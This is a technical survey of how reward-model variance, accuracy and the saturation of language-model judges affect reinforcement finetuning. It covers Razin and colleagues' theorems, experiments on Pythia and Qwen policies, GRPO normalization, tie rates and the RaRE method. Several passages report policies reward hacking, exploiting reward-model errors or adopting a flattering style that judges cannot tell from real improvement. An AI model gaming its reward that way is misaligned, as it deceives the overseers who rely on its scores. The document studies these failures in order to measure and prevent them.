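The medical fact checker gave equal rewards because it failed to tell claims apart, but a reward model can also give nearly equal scores while ranking every pair of answers correctly. Developers usually choose reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs a model ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A model that gives a good answer 0.502 and a bad one 0.501 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but a policy may learn far more slowly from the first model.

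### Why small differences give small gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, study the gradient of a policy's average reward V on a single prompt, which is the direction and strength of the push that training gives the parameters. For rewards between −1 and 1, they prove that

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards of the policy's answers, L is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ measures how strongly changes in the policy's parameters affect its raw outputs. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100.

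The gradient is an average over the policy's answers. Each answer contributes its advantage, r − V, times the direction that would make the answer more likely. The policy turns its raw outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps the length of that direction below 2Lγ. An answer whose reward is close to the average therefore contributes little. An answer with a very different reward could contribute a lot, but such answers must be rare if σ is small, and the average weights each answer by its probability.

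The exponent comes from balancing the contributions of these two groups. Answers within σ^(2/3) of the average reward contribute at most 2Lγσ^(2/3). By Chebyshev's inequality, all other answers have a total probability of at most σ²/σ^(4/3) = σ^(2/3). No reward is more than 2 away from the average, so these other answers contribute at most 4Lγσ^(2/3). Adding the two contributions gives the bound, 6Lγσ^(2/3). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter bound, 2Lγσ, so the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to σ.

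V does not appear in the bound, so, as with a zero-variance group, it makes no difference whether the answers are all good or all bad. PPO has the same problem, because its objective has the same gradient at the start of each iteration. The Adam optimizer doesn't solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and prompts with a small σ still contribute only a small part of that gradient.

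Razin and colleagues looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets contained many prompts on which σ was near zero although the average reward was far from the maximum, and reinforcement learning hardly improved the rewards on those prompts. Higher learning rates, a different sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not fix this. Training the policy on example answers first (supervised finetuning) helped, because it left far fewer prompts with a small σ. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after finetuning on examples for 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached with examples for all of them.

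### Accurate models that train slowly

Two years later, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, applied this result to the choice of a reward model. They assume that human preferences follow a true reward, which nobody can observe directly, and that the reward model is an imperfect substitute for it. Their first theorem gives a minimum for the time that training needs to raise the policy's average reward by a fixed amount:

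time ≥ C / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

The average is over the training prompts, using the policy's answers from before training. The theorem holds for the rise in any reward, including the true reward. C depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the policy's sensitivity to its parameters.

Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance makes both the initial gradient and the higher derivatives of the training objective small. The higher derivatives matter because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training begins. As a result, the parameters stay near their starting values for a long time, and so do the rewards.

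The theorem shows that training slows without limit as the variance approaches zero, but it can't predict how long a real run will take. The bound grows only tenfold when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. C also contains a factor of 1/(8L²), which is less than one two-millionth for answers of 512 tokens.

Their second theorem compares two reward models on one prompt, assuming a tabular policy, a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for every possible answer. One reward model ranks all answers correctly but gives them scores within an interval of width 1/T. The variance of its scores is at most 1/T², and training takes time at least proportional to T to achieve a given gain in true reward. T can be arbitrarily large, so training can be arbitrarily slow. The other model gives one very good answer a score of 1, gives every other answer a low score, and ranks those others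 in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet if the KL penalty is weak, the time training takes to achieve the same gain depends mainly on how likely the policy was to give the good answer at the start.

This inaccurate model is right about the only answer that matters, the one training will concentrate the policy on. Accuracy gives that answer no extra weight and counts every one of the thousands of misranked pairs of poor answers. The detailed version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it proves that accuracy alone doesn't determine how fast training goes, not that accurate models are slow.

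Multiplying all the scores by T would restore their original spread in this example. It would not help with a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to every answer the policy is likely to write and a high score to an answer the policy almost never writes. Such a model already uses the whole range of scores, and the variance of its scores is low only for this policy.

A third theorem builds on that dependence. Suppose A and B are both excellent answers. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. A policy that already writes A fairly often and almost never writes B learns quickly from the model that rewards A and arbitrarily slowly from the model that rewards B. The reverse is true for a policy that writes B fairly often and almost never writes A. Razin and colleagues give both policies the same average true reward at the start, so the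 difference can't come from one policy being better. The theorem gives a formal reason to expect the result with the medical checker, whose verdicts varied more for some policies than for others.

### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could measure, so they used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, after supervised finetuning on 10,000 examples. They trained five reward models on 33,135 prompts with pairs of answers that ArmoRM had ranked. The policy had written the answers for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts (on-policy pairs), depending on the reward model, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset (off-policy pairs).

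They made a sixth reward model by multiplying the true reward's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which leaves the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged. They then rescaled every reward model to have a variance of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of a model's total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which have no effect on training.

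| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Razin and colleagues trained the policy on another 8,284 prompts with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The policy wrote two answers per prompt, and each answer's advantage was its reward minus the other's. The researchers ran each setup three times and measured the gain in true reward after one epoch, which in their software covered half of the prompts.

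Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's answers. Its correlation with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers was lower still, at −0.507. The best predictor was an average of variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.940. In the first couple of epochs, training on a substitute could also beat training on the true reward.

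These correlations rest on only six reward models, and the values Razin and colleagues report are consistent with only one ranking by gain in true reward: 50%, 75%, 100%, 25%, the compressed true reward, and 0%. The compressed model, which is perfectly accurate, therefore came fifth, ahead of the 0% model, which has 58.7% accuracy. Among the five trained models, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together from the top of the table to the bottom, so they predict the gain equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Accuracy looks like a poor predictor because of the compressed model, which Razin and colleagues built to separate the two properties. They note that accuracy need not correlate negatively with the gain in other sets of reward models.

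The compressed model is also a special case. It matches the true reward on half of the prompts and barely separates answers on the other half, so slow progress is unsurprising. Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other fractions of prompts and compression factors. The slow start with the uncompressed true reward is better evidence, because nobody lowered its variance on purpose. About three quarters of its variation lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt.

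Their repetitions with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, gave weaker results. The table shows correlations with the gain in true reward after one epoch.

| Setup | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, another model as true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, first finetuned on UltraFeedback | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
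| Pythia-1B, another way of scaling rewards | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

So 0.834 is the highest of the five figures. In the fourth setup, the trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could predict little. In the fifth, Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by the typical spread of its scores within a prompt. This gave all the reward models the same average variance during training, so the first theorem gives no reason to expect training to be slower with one than with another. Accuracy was the better predictor in that setup. In every setup, though, variance correlated strongly (0.662 to 0.982) with the gain in the reward that the policy was trained on.

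### When accuracy matters more

High variance speeds up training toward the answers the reward model scores highly, but if the model is inaccurate, the true reward increases little. Razin and colleagues show this with four public reward models and six policies. The table gives the gain in true reward, again using RLOO.

| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
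| Pythia-1B | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.140 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.099 | 0.096 |

RM-Gemma-2B's scores had the highest variance for every policy, and every policy's score rose more with RM-Gemma-2B than with any other reward model. But RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate on the policies' answers, and it produced the smallest gain in true reward for four of the six policies. With Pythia-2.8B, the RM-Gemma-2B score rose by 0.583 and the true reward by 0.094.

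The table also shows that the best reward model differs among the three 1B policies. Llama-3.2-1B gained most with RM-Tulu-V2-8B and its Instruct version with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, by margins larger than the variation between runs. For all three larger policies, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best. These results suggest that the reversal the theorem proves possible often doesn't happen in practice.

Longer training also favours accuracy. In the Pythia experiment, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy trained on an imperfect reward model than when it trained on the true reward. With enough training on an imperfect model, the true reward could fall as the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less change from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. The case for variance is therefore strongest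 for short runs, and Razin and colleagues point out that developers commonly stop after a few epochs.

Variance doesn't matter in best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. If three answers score 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503, the reward model picks the third, just as it would if the scores were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the answer with the highest true reward, so no other reward model can do better. A developer who compares reward models by best-of-N could therefore choose one that trains a policy very slowly.

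### What GRPO's division changes

Unlike RLOO, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the size of reward differences. This is a serious objection to applying the theory to GRPO. After the division, the advantages have a standard deviation of 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound becomes 2Lγ regardless of the reward variance. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size for each prompt.

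Under GRPO with two answers per prompt, the better answer always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so only the ranking matters. In larger groups the spacing of the scores also matters, but compression doesn't change their relative spacing. So the compressed true reward should train a policy about as fast as the true reward itself, except where the differences between compressed scores are as small as the constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation.

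With an imperfect reward model, dividing by the rewards' standard deviation also magnifies noise on prompts with low variance, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved results with a reward model's noisy scores and had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards. A perfectly accurate model never misranks a pair, so it would avoid this problem in groups of two.

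Razin and colleagues ran GRPO only with the four public reward models and the three 1B policies. With Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest true gain, 0.131, against 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. With Llama-3.2-1B, all four gains lay between 0.274 and 0.290, and the differences were too small to distinguish from variation between runs. The Instruct version again gained most with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Gemma-2B still had the highest variance and the largest gain in its own score for all three policies. That gain is partly an effect of scale, because the same change in the policy moves the score more when scores vary more within prompts.

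These runs confirm that high variance doesn't guarantee a high true reward. The objection remains unanswered because Razin and colleagues did not train with the compressed true reward under GRPO. The theorem that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow is therefore best read as applying to methods that use reward differences at their original size.

### Later work

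*MMR1* (2025), a later report on training models that reason about images and text, adds to this theory by proving that the expected improvement from an update is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. It also extends the analysis to GRPO. Improvement here means an increase in the reward used for training, so the theorem holds equally for an inaccurate reward model.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to rubrics, in which a judge scores an answer on several criteria and averages the results. Averaging shrinks the variance unless the criteria are perfectly correlated. With two uncorrelated criteria of equal variance and equal weight, the average has half the variance of either one. An answer that is accurate but unclear gets about the same average as one that is clear but inaccurate, so the policy learns little from the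 difference. The average can still vary more than one of its criteria, as it does when one criterion varies and the other is constant.

Several studies confirm that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well it trains a policy, although they don't show that low reward variance is the reason. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. That fits the claim that a reward model's value depends on the policy, but a mismatched reward model may also be less accurate on the policy's answers.

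*R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had similar scores on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The collapse looks like reward hacking, since the reward rose steadily in both runs, which rules out slow optimization.

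*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise finds that the version of a judge that is most accurate on a fixed test does not necessarily produce the best policy. It also shows that which judge produces the better policy can depend on when training stops. A policy trained with a purpose-trained judge that reasons before its verdict peaked at an Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542.

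*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), from the same Princeton group as the 2025 theorems, qualifies them most directly by proving that a policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 1% for the best, 10% for the mediocre and 89% for the others combined. The average reward is −0.80. In the paper's simplified setting, an answer's raw score in the policy rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The rate is 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16 for the mediocre one, about nine times as fast. If the best answer is rare enough at the start, the policy moves almost entirely to the mediocre answer. Its rewards then hardly vary, so the gradient vanishes and training can stall for an arbitrarily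 long time.

A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids the trap, because only the best answer is then above average. Yet its reward variance at the start is 0.040, compared with 0.324 for the true reward. Choosing the reward with the higher initial variance, as Razin and colleagues recommend, would in this case favour the true reward, which leads into the trap. The variance before training does not show how long it will last.

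Shang and colleagues found a similar effect under GRPO, which suggests that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the answer followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the policy than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. But in some other cases with an easy and a hard instruction, the policy learned both with partial credit and failed under the all-or-nothing reward.

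They also looked for a better measure than accuracy, using 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their version of accuracy ignores a ranking error if every wrongly preferred answer still scores below the policy's average, because training won't reinforce such an answer. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was negative in some settings. It was also much weaker when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of on examples from the training prompts.

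## Language-model judges that give almost everyone full marks

A developer without a suitable reward model can prompt an ordinary language model to grade answers. This judge needs no training and can apply any criteria that fit in a prompt, but it may be far too generous. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to grade the reasoning that a policy wrote during training. The judge gave the maximum score to 573 of 600 logged samples, or 95.5%. The mean score was 0.990, so the other 27 samples averaged about 0.78.

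### A planner, an executor and a judge

Their system, TraceLift, divides the work between two models. The policy is a planner, which writes reasoning about a maths or programming problem but no final answer. A frozen executor, whose parameters never change, reads the problem and the reasoning and writes the answer or the program. Software then checks the result against tests or an answer key. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

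R = 0.5 · V + 0.5 · m · u

V is 1 if the executor's result passes and 0 if it fails. The judge supplies m, a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The uplift u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it, estimated from three attempts each. If the reasoning raises the executor from one success in three to two, u is 0.33. A quality score of 0.9 then adds 0.15 to the reward, and a score of 0.3 adds 0.05. When u is zero, the quality score has no effect, and when the reasoning lowers the executor's success rate, a higher score increases the penalty.

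Now suppose the judge gives every piece of reasoning full marks, so that m = 1. If the executor succeeds with probability q with the reasoning and q₀ without it, the expected reward is

0.5q + 0.5(q − q₀) = q − 0.5q₀

Every rollout in the group shares the same q₀, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. Only q still distinguishes the rollouts, and V already measures it. Han and colleagues prove that any constant score has this effect. Saturation therefore made the reward for sound and useful reasoning depend on usefulness alone.

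This is a milder failure than the collapse of the medical fact checker, because the remaining reward tested correctness rather than mostly format. The 27 exceptions also had limited influence. If such exceptions fall independently, about 31% of groups of eight contain at least one. But with an uplift of 0.33, a score of 0.78 instead of 1 lowers the reward by only 0.037, while passing the test adds 0.5. The exceptions would determine the direction of an update only where the other rewards were nearly equal.

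### A reward model trained on damaged reasoning

Han and colleagues' own judge is a reward model that they trained to notice flaws. They collected good reasoning for 3,000 maths problems and 3,000 programming problems, and had a language model make several flawed copies of each piece. Each copy contains one kind of error and keeps most of the original wording. In programming, the error might be a missing edge case or an algorithm too slow for the input. In maths, it might be a wrong operation, a confusion of units, or padding with no mathematical content.

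A prompted language model then scored every version on five criteria, and the reward model learned to predict those scores. Its training loss also included the term

log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁺ is its score for the original reasoning and s⁻ its score for a damaged copy from the same problem. Equal scores produce a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls as the original pulls ahead. A model that gives everything full marks therefore pays for it on every pair.

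On 299 maths problems held out from training, the reward model ranked the original above the damaged copy in 99.15% of 1,887 pairs. The originals averaged 0.933 and the copies 0.273. This shows that the model learned to detect the kinds of damage it had trained on, but not how widely its scores vary on a planner's own reasoning, where the errors are not planted. The prompted model that supplied the training scores had also separated good maths reasoning from bad, and its average score for each kind of damage was between 0.23 and 0.37. So a prompted judge with a written rubric can give low scores, at least when the errors are deliberate and its prompt includes the right answer, as it did here.

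The table gives the share of problems solved across four programming benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-7B as the planner.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (untrained planner) | 50.49% |
| Test result only | 52.28% |
| Test result, plus prompted judge × uplift | 51.54% |
| Test result, plus reward model × uplift (TraceLift) | 54.89% |
| Test result, plus reward model without uplift | 51.55% |
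| Reward model × uplift, without test result | 52.69% |

Training with the saturated judge scored 3.35 points lower than training with the reward model. According to Han and colleagues' proof, it should have done about as well as training with the test result alone. It should even have had a small advantage, because the executor's extra attempts make the estimate of q less noisy. Instead it scored 0.74 points lower than the test result alone, a difference of about nine problems out of 1,228 that probably reflects variation between runs. Another of their experiments also suggests such variation. Estimating the uplift from five attempts instead of three makes the estimate more precise, yet it lowered TraceLift's result by 1.71 points. Han and colleagues suggest that more averaging made the signal too cautious, but chance would also explain the drop.

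The advantage of the reward model is larger than either of these gaps, and TraceLift beat using the test result alone with all three planners tested, by 2.0 to 2.6 points on programming. The paper describes these results as averages over three seeds, but every HumanEval percentage corresponds to a whole number of the benchmark's 164 problems, which averages of three runs would rarely do. The table also shows that a wide spread of scores was not enough. Without the uplift, the reward model did no better than the saturated judge, presumably because it also rewarded reasoning that read well but didn't help the executor.

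### Counting ties within a group

A saturation rate over all samples is an imprecise guide to training because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often rewards are identical within each group of answers to a prompt. Its tie rate is the share of answer pairs within a group that receive identical rewards, averaged over groups. Its uniformity rate is the share of groups with zero variance, where every answer receives the same reward.

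They give the example of eight answers with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 15 of those pairs are tied at 0.8, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6%. The rewards still differ across the group, so it produces an update. The advantages are 0.47 for each of the six tied answers, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. The policy mainly learns to avoid the worst answer, and it learns nothing about which of the six tied answers is best.

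Zhang and colleagues trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question has its own rubric of weighted criteria. The judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, scores one criterion at a time, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The researchers compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained policies on two test sets per subject, which gives 16 comparisons.

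Even true-or-false verdicts gave most groups a range of scores to learn from, because a rubric with several criteria allows many different totals. Tie rates with these verdicts were between 26% and 38%, and uniformity rates were between 3% and 8%. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven.

### Whether fewer ties produced better policies

Policies trained on ratings had a higher mean score than those trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons. A fair coin would give at least 10 heads in 16 tosses about 23% of the time. In 11 of the comparisons, the difference was smaller than the combined standard deviation of the two sets of runs. Only two differences were more than twice the combined standard deviation, and they were in opposite directions. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.589 after training on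 GPT-OSS-20B's ratings and 0.557 after training on its verdicts. On the science test set, the same policy scored 0.505 after training on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's ratings and 0.516 after training on its verdicts.

Ratings won seven of eight comparisons with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, and three of eight with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. But each pair of trained policies counts twice, once per test set, so the seven wins come from only four pairs. A check with 7-billion-parameter policies, which used each policy's best checkpoint, favoured ratings on three of four test sets, by 0.004 to 0.024.

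More accurate judging doesn't explain the pattern. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models. With ratings, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in all four settings, although the policies trained on it mostly improved. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct became more accurate in three of four, but its policies mostly did not improve. The comparison is imperfect because accuracy is defined differently for the two formats. A true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating that misses the reference by one point still scores 0.9. This partial credit also helps ratings look more stable when the judge repeats a judgement, as they did in seven of eight settings.

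Other experiments in the paper test more directly whether ties matter, because some changes to the judge's instructions sharply raised the tie rate. Both cases below use true-or-false verdicts, with Qwen3-1.7B as the policy.

| Judge and subject | Instructions | Tie rate | Uniform groups | Scores on the two test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Explanation, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261, 0.321 |
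| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262, 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, science | One criterion per call | 26.3% | 2.6% | 0.558, 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, science | All criteria in one call | 63.6% | 33.8% | 0.547, 0.494 |

In medicine, the tie rate doubled and more than a third of the groups gave no training signal, yet the policy performed just as well. In science, a similar rise in ties accompanied lower scores, but putting all the criteria into one call also made the judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured the rates over the first 80 training steps of one run per setting, so the other runs may have differed. Still, the medical result shows that training can lose many comparisons without measurable harm to the policy, perhaps because the remaining groups provided the same information.

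### What a tie conceals

Two answers can tie because the judge can't distinguish them or because its scale is too coarse to record the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) separated these cases with GPT-5 as the judge. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave 66.5% of similar answer pairs the same score. Landesberg then showed it two answers side by side and asked which was better. Among 3,662 tied pairs whose reference scores differed, GPT-5 chose one answer 97.9% of the time, and its choices were 78.5% accurate. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart.

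Many of the ties therefore concealed a real preference, even though the judge had 101 possible scores to choose from. The experiment tested choosing between finished answers, not training a policy. It also shows why a judge's overall agreement with a reference is a poor measure of how useful the judge is in GRPO. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference at 0.47 across all answers but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers.

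*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a simulated moon-landing task with two versions of Gemini Flash as judges. The stronger version ranked descriptions of landings more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately. The stronger judge's scores clustered at the extremes, with 274 descriptions at 0 and 731 at 9, so half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the same descriptions, 2.7% of pairs tied.

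How tightly scores cluster depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level maths, two GPT-OSS models spread their scores over a scale from 1 to 10, while two Qwen3 models put most of theirs near 10. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* that the scale's range and how finely it is divided also change the scores, and that larger judges are less sensitive to these choices.

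The criteria can also be the cause. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) attributes nearly all the groups in its training runs where every answer got the same reward to rubrics that every answer had learned to satisfy, and almost none to rubrics that rejected everything. A fixed rubric therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves. To address this, *RuACT* (2026) splits a saturated criterion into finer ones. A language model proposes candidates without seeing the answers, and the system keeps up to three that some answers in the current group meet and others fail. This guarantees that rewards differ, but not that the differences are meaningful, since a criterion that the judge scored at random would usually pass the same test.

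### Changes that yes-or-no verdicts cannot detect

A yes-or-no verdict also discards how clearly an answer met or missed the criterion. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) analyzes this loss by assuming that the judge has an underlying score for each criterion and returns yes when the score exceeds a fixed cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6 and training doubles every score's distance from it. An answer at 0.5 drops to 0.4 and one at 0.7 rises to 0.8. The failing answers are now worse, but the verdicts and rewards are the same, so the rewards do not discourage this change.

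If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of answers that pass a cutoff t is Φ((μ − t)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With t = 0.6, a policy with μ = 0.7 and σ = 0.1 passes 84% of the time, and so does a policy with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, so the pass rate alone can't determine both μ and σ. Cole proves that knowing how the verdicts on all criteria vary together is still not enough, because the scores on each criterion can be stretched around its cutoff without changing any verdict.

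A third grade, such as "partially met", adds a second cutoff and so a second equation for μ and σ. If that cutoff is 0.4, the first policy falls below it 0.13% of the time and the second 2.3% of the time, so the two policies now get different distributions of grades. Under the normal model, two fixed cutoffs are enough to determine both μ and σ, so further grades don't help against this kind of stretch. Cole therefore recommends rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 instead of pass or fail.

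Scoring at a finer resolution does not fix another problem. Criteria such as clarity, thoroughness and soundness tend to rise and fall together, as if they shared a common factor. If a policy adopts a flattering or polished style that raises each criterion's score in proportion to its dependence on that factor, the scores change exactly as they would after a real improvement. Cole constructed two cases with identical grades for which the model predicted an 18-percentage-point difference in correct answers. Only evidence from outside the judge, such as an answer key, could distinguish them.

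To test the theory, Cole trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and had a larger Qwen model grade it on seven criteria. Cole then stretched the fitted scores by a factor of 1.5, one criterion at a time, on two sets of maths and science problems. None of the 14 stretches could be detected from the yes-or-no verdicts. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is a best case, because the test used both exact score distributions.

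This shows that the blind spot exists, but not that policies move into it during training. Cole made the stretches by hand, and four searches through real training outputs found no harmful change that produced the same verdicts as a genuine improvement would. The normal model also fitted only approximately on maths and science, and it failed on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations and the kind of open-ended task that most needs a language-model judge.

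The evidence from real verdicts that a middle grade is useful is weaker than it appears. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) let judges answer 0, 0.5 or 1 about an agent's use of tools and found that removing the 0.5 completely changed the ranking of the judges. But it removed the 0.5 by counting every 0.5 as a correct verdict, so judges that often gave 0.5 were bound to rise in the ranking.

### RaRE: using confidence and disagreement

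Before a language-model judge prints a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible digit. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both ratings print as 4, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 3.6. *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes using the expected rating as the score, because using only the most likely digit loses such differences.

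Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, apply the idea to training in a method called RaRE. Two judges read an answer with its whole rubric and rate it from 1 to 5. For each judge, RaRE calculates the expected rating E and a confidence

c = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating)

It then averages the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence. In the example above, both variances are 0.24 and both confidences 0.81.

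RaRE also filters answers whose two ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, usually 30% or 1.2 points. Each filtered answer receives the average reward of the unfiltered answers in its group, which makes its advantage zero. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with different judges and graded the results on HealthBench.

| Judges and reward | HealthBench score |
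|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| The same with the filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, expected ratings | 0.330 |
| The same with the filter | 0.364 |

Without the filter, the combined expected ratings of DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than either judge's ordinary ratings. With the filter, they produced the best policy, and a grader from another model family also ranked it first. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the full method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant over five seeds.

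However, the filter's effect is erratic. Liu and colleagues varied its threshold, with Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, and tested the policies on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts.

| Filter acts on gaps above | Answers filtered | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0.314 |
| 35% of the scale | 2% | 0.273 |
| 30% | 5% | 0.330 |
| 25% | 9% | 0.301 |
| 15% | 14% | 0.251 |

Filtering out 5% of the answers helped, but filtering out 2% or 9% did harm. Liu and colleagues read this as a narrow optimum, and a second sweep, with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, also peaked at a threshold of 30%. But the score in that sweep jumped from 0.235 to 0.365 between thresholds of 25% and 30%, which looks more like variation between training runs than a property of the filter. They confirmed the chosen setting on prompts they had not used to select it, which guards against a lucky choice of prompts but doesn't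 rule out a lucky training run.

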